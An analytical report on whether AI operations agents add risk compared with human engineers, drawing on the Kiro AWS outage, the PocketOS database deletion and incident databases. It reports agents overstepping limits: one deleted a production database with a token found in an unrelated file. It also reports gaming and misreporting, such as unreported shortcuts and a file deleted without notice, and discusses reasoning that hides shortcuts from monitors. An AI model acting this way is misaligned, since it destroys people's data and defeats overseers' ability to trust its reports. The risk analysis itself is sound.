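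They didn't measure safety either, for example by counting how often the agent gave bad advice and an engineer followed it. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that one recent outage on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. D'Antonio and Xie's agent made a similar but harmless mistake. It proposed a runbook step that checked a nonexistent log file, and a reviewer caught the error.

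The study shows how a company report's conclusions can be more optimistic than its data justify. Readers can notice this only if the report includes the data, which Malik's doesn't.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system behind Cost Explorer, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

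Amazon agrees there was an outage but disputes much of the rest. The table includes its statements to the newspaper and to GeekWire, a technology news site.

| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Approval | Nobody gave the second approval that such a change would normally need | By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts |
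| Other outages | An AI tool was also involved in an earlier AWS outage | The other event took place elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The deletion probably happened, since Amazon has the records and was keen to correct the newspaper's other claims. Amazon's statement lists new safeguards but doesn't describe how engineers restored the service.

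The loss was small, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage. The Financial Times describes a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 as far more severe. Ars Technica reprinted the newspaper's article, by Rosner-Uddin (2026), under the headline *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*. Anyone who recorded the outage's severity from that headline would greatly overestimate it.

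### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon told the Financial Times that the outage was "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Its argument has three steps:

1. A misconfigured role gave the engineer, and therefore Kiro, too much access.
2. Any developer tool, or a person typing commands by hand, could have caused the same outage with that access.
3. The cause was therefore the user's mistake and not the AI.

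The first step is probably true. But employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If so, the agent's excessive access came partly from a general policy, not just from one engineer's mistake.

The second step is also true, but it doesn't support the third. A person could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't mean a person was as likely to cause it as an agent. If 1,000 engineers and 1,000 agents each faced the same fault with the same excessive access, and one engineer and 20 agents deleted the environment, the agents would have been 20 times as likely to cause the outage.

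An outage can also have more than one cause, so finding a user error doesn't rule out an AI error. In this invented example, correct permissions would have prevented all 20 of the agents' deletions, and giving the work to engineers would have prevented about 19. The misconfigured role was therefore a cause of 100% of the agents' outages, and the choice of an agent was a cause of about 95%. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the outages had both causes. The AI's involvement would be a coincidence only if engineers with the same access deleted environments about as often as agents do.

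There is little evidence on whether AI agents add risk compared with human operators. In The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), the writer accepts that a person could have caused the outage but, while admitting to not being an engineer, doubts that an engineer would deliberately scrap and rebuild a system just to make a change. The tests by Ji and colleagues also suggest that agents add risk, because their agents acted almost as readily when a mistake would be irreversible as when it could be undone, but those agents used small models.

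However, people can also delete things by accident while making an ordinary change. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) describes Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds systems from a template. Some edits to a template make CloudFormation replace a resource, and an engineer in a hurry can overlook this. If Kiro made that kind of mistake, the gap between agents and people may be much smaller than in the example.

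#### The missing second approval

The Financial Times says changes such as deleting a live system normally need a second approval. Using Kiro without that approval may have added risk, even if Kiro is no more likely than an engineer to delete a live system. The human-only baseline would include the approval, so the agent could do worse than the baseline even if it is no worse an operator than an engineer.

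But Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the outage, which suggests that some engineers may also have been making unreviewed changes. If so, the human baseline was riskier than the newspaper's account implies.

#### Motives and other causes

Both sides have reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells Kiro to customers. Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, can't recall Amazon publishing a similar rebuttal about a routine outage that nobody blamed on AI. The newspaper's sources include unnamed employees, and some Amazon employees were sceptical of AI tools that managers were pressing them to use.

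A similar dispute followed the outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, and that someone deleted the reference before managers met to discuss the incidents. The deletion could be a cover-up or the correction of a mistake. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI", because Amazon's systems had allowed one team's error to spread too far. This is the same argument as in December. The bad advice and the missing limit on its effects may both have been necessary for the outage.

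Amazon also cut jobs in this period. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers said the cuts had led to more incidents needing a rapid response each day. A rise in Amazon's incidents therefore wouldn't show how much risk its AI tools had added, even if it coincided exactly with their introduction.

A company can calculate net operational risk without deciding who was at fault. But if it records every agent's accident as a user error, its records will show no accidents caused by agents, even if agents often delete things by mistake.

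### The PocketOS database

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, a coding agent used access that nobody had meant to give it. On 24 April 2026, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the program Cursor, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched the code for a way to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task.

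Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported on X that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database and all the backups on the same volume. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, which took nine seconds (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

At least three safeguards were missing:

- The token allowed far more than PocketOS realised, including deleting production data.
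- Railway didn't ask for confirmation before deleting the volume.
- The recent backups were on the same volume as the database.

Rental businesses lost access to their reservations and customer records, and PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Accounts differ on whether all the data was recovered. Cyera, a security company, reported a month later that some recent data was permanently lost. But Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway restored the lost data from off-site backups, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* also records that Railway helped recover it. Recovery is therefore more likely.

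The off-site backups greatly reduced the severity of the incident. Estimates of the disruption range from 30 hours to more than two days. If every user had lost the whole service for that long, the loss would be around 30 to 50 service-hours, plus the work of sorting out the bookings. In the invented month in the section on calculating net risk, a destroyed database counts as 2,000 service-hours. Without Railway's copy, PocketOS would have lost three months of data, and a figure of 2,000 might have been realistic.

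The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some details of what the agent did and why come from the chatbot itself, so we should be careful with them. Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it produced what he calls a confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that already assumed wrongdoing.

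The case is a better test of Amazon's argument than the AWS outage. A person with the same token could also have deleted the volume, but someone working on a test system would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a token, use it without checking what it controlled, and delete a disk to get past a login problem. The token had been a hazard since PocketOS created it, but it did no harm until the agent looked for a way around the login problem. Agents that keep trying alternatives after a refusal will probably find such hazards more often than people do, although one case isn't enough to estimate how much more often.

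This also means that a company can't rely on its own description of an agent's access. The PocketOS agent was nominally working in a test environment, but it had access to everything that any credential within its reach could open. All three missing safeguards would also have protected the company from a person's mistake, just as working backups would have protected GitLab in 2017.

### The Swedish television season

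On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November (summarised in Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent had erased all of it, destroying many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it hadn't heard about any AI.

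TV4's denials then became stronger. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, as saying that the cause was the "human factor" and "not AI". She also said it wasn't an AI agent "that acted independently", which, as Landymore points out, left open the possibility that someone had been using one. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that by 19 October TV4 had investigated and found that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved.

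The chain of events is therefore much less certain than in the other two cases:

| Link | First report | TV4's account |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Not known | Not known |
| Permission | Mastiff gave an agent access to the server | A person had access |
| Action | The agent deleted the edited season | A person deleted it by mistake |
| Missing safeguard | A copy of the finished edit | A working backup |
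| Loss | The whole edit | The whole edit, and a delay until 2027 |
| Recovery | Editing from scratch | Editing from scratch, with the raw footage intact |

TV4's account is currently the more credible one. It comes from an investigation, and TV4 doesn't sell AI agents, so it has less to gain than Amazon from clearing them of blame. TV4 is still an interested party, and the newspaper's sources may have known something it didn't. But without further evidence, this case shouldn't count as a failure of an AI agent.

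The claim that an AI agent had deleted the season spread anyway. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup in the line below its headline, but the article itself still states that an agent deleted the season. If TV4 is right, this was a human accident, and foreign technology sites probably would not have covered a Swedish production company's backup problem if nobody had mentioned AI.

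### Collections of incidents

Several organisations collect cases like these, but their totals depend heavily on how they find and count cases. The totals are therefore weak evidence that agents are dangerous or becoming more so.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) covers the Kiro outage. The database normally accepts an incident only if someone has reported it elsewhere, so its coverage depends on what the press chooses to report. It groups similar events under the first one as "variants", so ten companies losing data in the same way could appear as one incident. The Kiro entry has five reports attached. Three are news articles that retell the Financial Times' story, one is Amazon's reply and one is a blog post, so the number of reports doesn't measure independent confirmation. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, a billing tool, among the AI systems involved. An automatic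 classifier labels AI as the main cause, although the description mentions that Amazon disputes this.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically collects cases from news sites and summarises them with AI. Its *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes at least two AWS outages to Kiro, while Amazon acknowledges only one at AWS. Its *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages at both AWS and the shopping site to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved or that the incidents affected AWS. Some of the monitor's claims may be correct, but it has no information beyond the news reports.

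#### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest count comes from *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a Cyera study by Halamish and Tokarev (2026). They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, partly from the AI Incident Database and the OECD. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to remove irrelevant cases and sort the rest, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

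It isn't clear what the 188 cases are. The study describes them as harm without an attacker and also as cases involving corporate production environments. In a post on the DEV Community site, Cyera says they "hit production". These definitions overlap but aren't the same. The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, so either some cases are counted more than once or the categories include cases from outside the 188.

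Many of the incidents are also unrelated to operational risk as defined here, such as robotaxis that stranded passengers, a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital, and an agent that erased most of a user's Windows drive. The closest matches are 65 cases of deletion and 30 of disruption, and those 30 include the robotaxis. Some cases may be duplicates, such as the three that each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop.

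Cyera sells data security and benefits if companies worry about agents, but its argument that many incidents never become public is convincing. A company that restores a deleted table has no reason to tell anyone, so the true number of agent accidents is almost certainly much higher than 188. For the same reason, we can't use that figure to estimate how often accidents happen.

#### Why a rising count gives no rate

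Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp increase from December. They connect the increase with the spread of coding agents in companies. If they are right, the increase is at least partly an increase in exposure. The number of cases in a collection depends on three things:

Public cases = agents' actions × share that do harm × share of harmful actions that collectors find

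The invented example below shows how the count can rise steeply while agents become safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions on live systems | 10 million | 100 million |
| Harmful actions per million | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful actions | 100 | 500 |
| Share that collectors find | 10% | 20% |
| Public cases | 10 | 100 |

The number of public cases can grow tenfold even if each action is half as likely to do harm. The share of incidents that collectors find can easily double after a famous accident, because journalists look for similar stories and users post their own. If readers later lose interest in stories about deleted databases, the count could fall while agents become more harmful.

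In this example, if each harmful action did the same damage, agents would still cause customers five times as much harm in the second year. But the collections don't include cases where an engineer deletes the wrong volume, so they can't show whether people doing the same work would have caused less harm.

The FCA's data give an idea of how many human incidents stay out of the news. At 23 financial firms, changes to live systems caused between 14,000 and 20,000 incidents in 2019. Cyera found 188 cases involving AI agents worldwide in almost three years. The firms counted every incident they recorded, while Cyera could count only cases that had been made public, so its much lower figure doesn't show that AI agents are safer.

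## Why hidden decision-making makes the risk harder to estimate

A company that gives an AI agent operational access has to estimate how often the agent will do serious harm before it has done any. For human engineers, records like the FCA's give a usable rate even though nobody knows what each engineer was thinking. A new agent has no such record, and the company can't make up for this by predicting what the agent will do. This second problem is opacity, which means that an observer can't see in advance why an agent will take an action.

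The argument that opacity makes the risk harder to estimate has three premises:

1. Estimating a rare failure before it happens requires either a long record under stable conditions or an understanding of what triggers the failure.
2. Agents that have only recently received operational access have a short record.
3. Nobody can reliably read their decisions in advance, so many of the triggers are unknown.

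If all three are true, any honest estimate has to cover a wide range.

PostgreSQL's developers wrote its code and can read it, so they know without counting crashes that the server may shut down when its log disk is full. Nobody can read a language model's billions of numerical weights that way, so estimating its risk requires a record of its failures.

The first premise has an exception, because a company can sometimes limit a risk without estimating it. An agent that really has no way to delete a file won't delete one, whatever happens inside the model. The argument therefore applies only to harm within the agent's reach, though the agent at PocketOS could reach much more than the company thought.

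### The same average with a wider range

Opacity doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to delete anything. Suppose a company knows from long experience that its engineers destroy data in 2 of every 100,000 changes. It thinks there is a 90% chance that a new agent does so in 1 of every 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in 11. The agent's average is also 2. With 12,000 changes a year, the results are:

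| | Engineers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected data losses in a year | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chance of at least one | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Chance of at least two | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Chance of at least three | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The agent is more likely than the engineers to get through the year without losing data, but it is also almost eight times as likely to lose data three or more times. A company that cares only about the expected total has no reason to prefer either, but one that could survive losing one database and not three should prefer the engineers.

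The wider range matters less when the company can undo the damage. It could try the agent, count its failures and withdraw it if the rate turned out to be 11. The agent has a 90% chance of being half as dangerous as the company's engineers, so the uncertainty would even be a reason to run the trial. But if each failure destroys data permanently, the company may have to lose several databases to learn the true rate.

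In a careless estimate, a range that seems neutral can raise the average risk. If an analyst estimates the risk at about 1 in 50,000, give or take a factor of ten, the range runs from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000. The average of those two figures is about 1 in 9,900, which is about five times the original estimate. This increase comes from how the analyst expressed the uncertainty, not from the agent's behavior.

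Hidden decision-making can also raise the actual risk if reviewers let more harmful commands through when they can't see why an agent chose them. This effect is part of the review gate's miss rate, which a company can measure.

### Small changes in wording and context

An AI agent may produce different results when it runs the same task twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the random choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

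The consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in a different order. In operations, the order can determine whether an agent fixes a problem or causes serious damage. For example, deleting a table is reversible only if the agent backs it up first.

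Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse with the new wording, although nearly all of them handled broken tools and failed requests well. The vague instructions that Ji and colleagues tested left out information, so a person might have struggled with them too, but few engineers would treat "end my plan" differently from "cancel my subscription". A company that tests an agent a hundred times with one sentence therefore learns less than it thinks about how the agent will respond when an engineer words the request differently.

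An agent that could identify when it was likely to fail would be much less of a problem. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates fairly well on average, but it didn't consistently separate successes from failures. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence after every repair and succeeds nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer can't use those reports to find the repair that failed. The agents also reported their confidence only after finishing, which is too late to prevent a mistaken deletion.

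The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones in the customer service tasks. Average risk can therefore fall a lot while individual failures remain about as hard to foresee. None of these tasks involved repairing servers, so the effects may be larger or smaller in operations.

### New versions and old records

A record of safe repairs is evidence mainly about the model, instructions and tools that produced it. If a company replaces the model every four months and its agents make 1,500 changes a month, each version will make at most 6,000 changes. If each version destroys data once in 10,000 changes, as in the invented month, there is a 55% chance that the company will replace a given version before it destroys any data. That version's clean record will be weak evidence about the next one.

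Models can differ widely in how often they take improper shortcuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests of this by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra took improper shortcuts in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

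These two models come from different developers, so the gap is probably much larger than a routine update would produce. But it shows what could happen if a company switched to a cheaper supplier and kept relying on its old agent's record. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a model's developer gives some indication of its likely rate.

An agent's old record still has some use after an update, because the permissions, gates and backups may be the same and past incidents can serve as tests for the new version. New versions are usually better on average, but that doesn't show they are better at avoiding the rare deletion that the company most needs to prevent.

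### What written reasoning leaves out

Before they act, many models write out their reasoning in text usually called the chain of thought. Reading it is the closest an engineer can get to seeing a decision in advance. The text is useful only to the extent that it includes the real reasons for the decision.

Google accidentally showed how training can weaken that connection. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

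The number of shortcuts didn't fall. Google puts the increase in features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut at 26%. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same amount, the change looks like this:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts rose by a quarter, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that they fell by about a tenth. A search for words related to shortcuts would have been even more misleading, because those words became 61% less frequent.

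In a small run that Google didn't use for any production model, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often as its written reasoning was penalized. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the text probably caused the decline. A company that buys access to a model usually can't check whether its developer made a similar mistake. Still, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts even at the end, so reading an agent's reasoning is worth doing as long as nobody treats reasoning that shows no problems as proof of a safe plan.

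Avoiding Google's mistake may not be enough to keep reasoning honest. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an agent that is rewarded for completing its task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 for getting caught. An agent that follows the rules and completes half its tasks averages 5 points per task. An agent that breaks the rules, completes every task and gets caught a fifth of the time averages 6. Training would then favour breaking the rules as long as the monitor caught less than a quarter of the violations.

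Baum argues that the same incentive can favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent justifies whichever action training rewards most, even if nobody grades the reasoning. An agent might write that a backup is "probably outdated" because agents that wrote such things during training finished more tasks. An engineer who read this before approving a deletion would see what looked like a real reason to approve it. Baum's analysis is theoretical, so it explains how such reasoning could arise but not how common it is in the agents that companies use.

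The UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

### Explanations after a failure

When someone asks an agent to explain its actions after an accident, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, including the question. This explanation is not a log of the computation that produced the command. The PocketOS agent's apology was one such explanation.

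Such an answer may be correct. If the conversation shows that the agent read an outdated wiki page and then followed it, the agent can point this out, but so can anyone else who reads the conversation. One way to test an explanation is to give the conversation to a different model and ask it why the first agent acted as it did. If the two explanations are much the same, the agent's own account probably adds no information beyond what is in the logs.

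An agent's wrong explanation of an incident can also make the next risk estimate less accurate. Suppose an agent deletes a volume and says it ignored a rule against destructive commands. The company rewrites the rule in capital letters and lowers its estimate of the risk. If the agent mistook the volume for a test copy and would have deleted it however the rule was worded, the risk hasn't changed. A log of commands, file accesses and permissions is a better starting point because it doesn't depend on the agent's later explanation.

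### Shared flaws in copies of one model

A common-mode failure happens when one flaw makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. A company may run hundreds of copies of one agent, all with the same weights.

Suppose 100 copies of an AI agent each manage one database, and an unusual alert reaches all of them on the same night. Each has a 1% chance of responding by deleting its database.

| | Independent errors | One flaw shared by all copies |
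|---|---|---|
| Expected number of databases lost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing a given database and its replica | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last row matters most for recovery. Companies keep replicas because two copies are unlikely to fail at once, but this protection mostly disappears if the same flawed agent maintains both.

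Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found makes copies less likely to fail all at once, because they may respond differently to the same situation. Ordinary scripts are close to the right-hand column, and so is a team of engineers who all follow one faulty runbook. But an engineer can read a script or a runbook before using it. A company can have its agents act on a few databases first, so that a shared flaw shows up before it reaches all 100.

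#### When one model checks another

Sharing flaws is also a problem when a company uses a second model as a gate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If an agent accepts 10% of unsafe deletions as safe and its checker accepts 5%, the share that both accept depends heavily on ρ. The two middle rows use average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one method of reading the models' internal activity.

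| Relation between the errors | ρ | Unsafe deletions that both accept, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 50 |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 220 |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 285 |
| The checker's errors are all ones the agent makes too | 0.69 | 500 |

A company that multiplied the two error rates would expect 50 failures but might get 220 or 285. It would probably not notice in advance that its estimate was too low, because two models that share an error give the same wrong answer.

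Choosing a checker from another developer can help only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families with this method, and a different method showed no improvement. The gain is larger in the table because the error rates are lower, so correlation accounts for more of the total. But if the checker from a different family had an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, both models would accept about 334 unsafe deletions, more than with the accurate checker from the same family.

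Better models may make this harder. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. With three wrong options, random mistakes would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the mistakes they do make are less likely to cause a disagreement. They also make fewer mistakes, so they don't necessarily let through more harmful actions in total.

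Neither study tested agents on live systems. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on general claims, including some about film reviews and short texts. Still, their result is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's figure of 89% for its classifier. The dangerous commands behind that figure were planted, so it can't be used to estimate how often a classifier shares the agent's own mistakes. The 17% miss rate on real cases is more relevant.

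### People can't fully explain themselves either

Human decisions are also hidden, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about its cause, which an observer could also have come up with.

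An engineer's account of an outage may therefore be no better than an agent's. Companies have never needed to know what engineers were thinking in order to estimate their failure rates. The FCA's 1.6% comes from counting incidents and changes. Insurers also price car insurance without knowing why a given driver will brake too late.

A long track record makes hidden reasoning mostly irrelevant for any operator, human or AI. This is a good argument against disqualifying agents for hidden reasoning alone, but a much weaker defence of present risk estimates, because human engineers differ from agents in several ways that make them easier to predict.

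People make familiar errors, such as mixing up two windows, skipping a step or misjudging a situation at 3 a.m., and techniques like HEART list the conditions that make these errors more likely, even if their estimates are rough. Researchers are still working out the equivalent list for agents. Few companies would have guessed that an agent could destroy recoverable data by opening a SQLite file to inspect it, although an engineer who didn't know SQLite well could do the same.

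People also give some warning that they might make a mistake. A tired or unsure engineer may slow down, ask a colleague or refuse to touch a system, and long-time colleagues know what that engineer is bad at. The small models that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when a mistake would be irreversible as when it would be contained. Human warning signs are still far from perfect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, most people who missed an agent's mistake were confident they hadn't missed one.

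An engineer knows they will have to answer for deleting a customer database, which gives them a reason to check the server name twice, though it doesn't make their later explanation accurate. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A company can still hold the person who deployed an agent responsible. This gives that person a reason to limit the agent's access, but it can't make the agent hesitate before acting.

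Finally, human operators have a longer track record than AI agents, and it stays relevant for longer. A company's staff changes gradually, whereas a model update can slightly change how every agent that uses it makes decisions, all at once.

The comparison with insurance has the same difficulties. Pricing a risk from past claims works best when there are many similar customers whose accidents are mostly independent, and when the future resembles the past. New versions of an agent make past claims a less reliable guide, and a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers in one day. Insurers can still offer cover by charging more and capping payouts, but the higher price then partly reflects their uncertainty. The existence of insurance for agents therefore wouldn't show that anyone had estimated the risk precisely.

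#### Where the objection holds

When failures are frequent and reversible, a company can estimate their rate well enough from the agent's track record, even if nobody can explain its individual decisions. For example, the company could use the record of one version of an agent that has restarted services 10,000 times in the company's own systems, with 50 failures.

Estimates of human risk are also imprecise for the worst losses. Nobody knows how often engineers delete the wrong database, so a company comparing an agent with its staff is comparing two wide ranges of possible risk. The agent's range is probably wider, but a company that treats the human figure as certain will overstate how much wider. A newly hired engineer with broad permissions and no history at the company is also quite hard to predict.

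Agents are easier to test than human operators because evaluators can repeat a situation. Nobody could rerun the GitLab incident to measure how often the engineer would have run the command on the wrong server at 11 p.m. A company can run repeated trials of an agent on a copy of its database, varying the wording, alerts and server names. These trials won't cover every unusual situation in production, and the company has to repeat them after each update. But they can reveal a dangerous trigger that wouldn't have shown up in the agent's reasoning or in a year of production without incidents.

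## How to measure the difference in a real organisation

Repeated trials on a copy of a company's systems can expose an agent's weaknesses, but they don't show whether the company loses more with agents than with engineers on its live systems. To measure that, the company has to give both groups similar incidents and count their losses the same way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has worked on a very similar problem for years.

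### The Waymo precedent

According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reported this difference as an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles doesn't make a comparison valid if geography and operating conditions differ. To account for these differences, Waymo uses human crashes from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per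 mile than local drivers, but only 66% fewer than drivers in Phoenix.

The incidents being compared must also be similar in severity. Operators of driverless cars have had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reviewed the operators' reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough that a person would probably have told the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). After removing the rest, IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own result.

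Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion would still hold.

People still disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo argues that the average is right for measuring its effect on present road safety, and says there is no public data for a similar comparison with taxi drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises an estimate of one crash per 15,414 miles for human ride-hail drivers, because its assumptions made those drivers look worse than they are. That is 65 crashes per million miles, about 20 times the national rate of police-reported crashes per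 vehicle, probably mostly because the two figures differ in what they count as a crash.

Even a well-matched comparison can leave out how many people were exposed to harm. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found injuries in 28% of crashes with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. About 42% of this gap disappeared when Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Similarly, an operations agent that mostly works on systems with few users would look safe because its failures would affect few people.

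Operations lacks several things that made the driverless-car studies possible. It has no natural unit like the mile, and no public records from which to build a human baseline. US operators of driverless cars must report crashes to a federal regulator, but a company whose agent deletes a table can usually keep it private. Outages are also harder to compare than injuries, because an hour's outage can be a nuisance for one company and a disaster for another. And few companies make enough changes to observe rare failures.

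A company can assign its own incidents at random to AI agents or human operators. This is a big advantage over Waymo's researchers, who can't decide which trips a driverless car makes and which a person makes.

### One way of counting for agents and engineers

The best unit of exposure is the incident for repairs and the change for planned work. Commands are a poor unit because an agent that runs 200 harmless commands per repair would look very safe per command.

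Failures by agents and human operators need to be counted in the same unit. Waymo warns against comparing crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Similarly, if an agent's change and an engineer's change together cause an outage, the company should count two failed changes, one for the agent and one for the engineer.

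*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing automated and human driving. One is to report incidents per unit of exposure instead of exposure per incident. Going from one failure per 50 changes to one per 100 prevents half of the failures, while going from one per 100 to one per 150 prevents only a third, even though both add 50 changes per failure.

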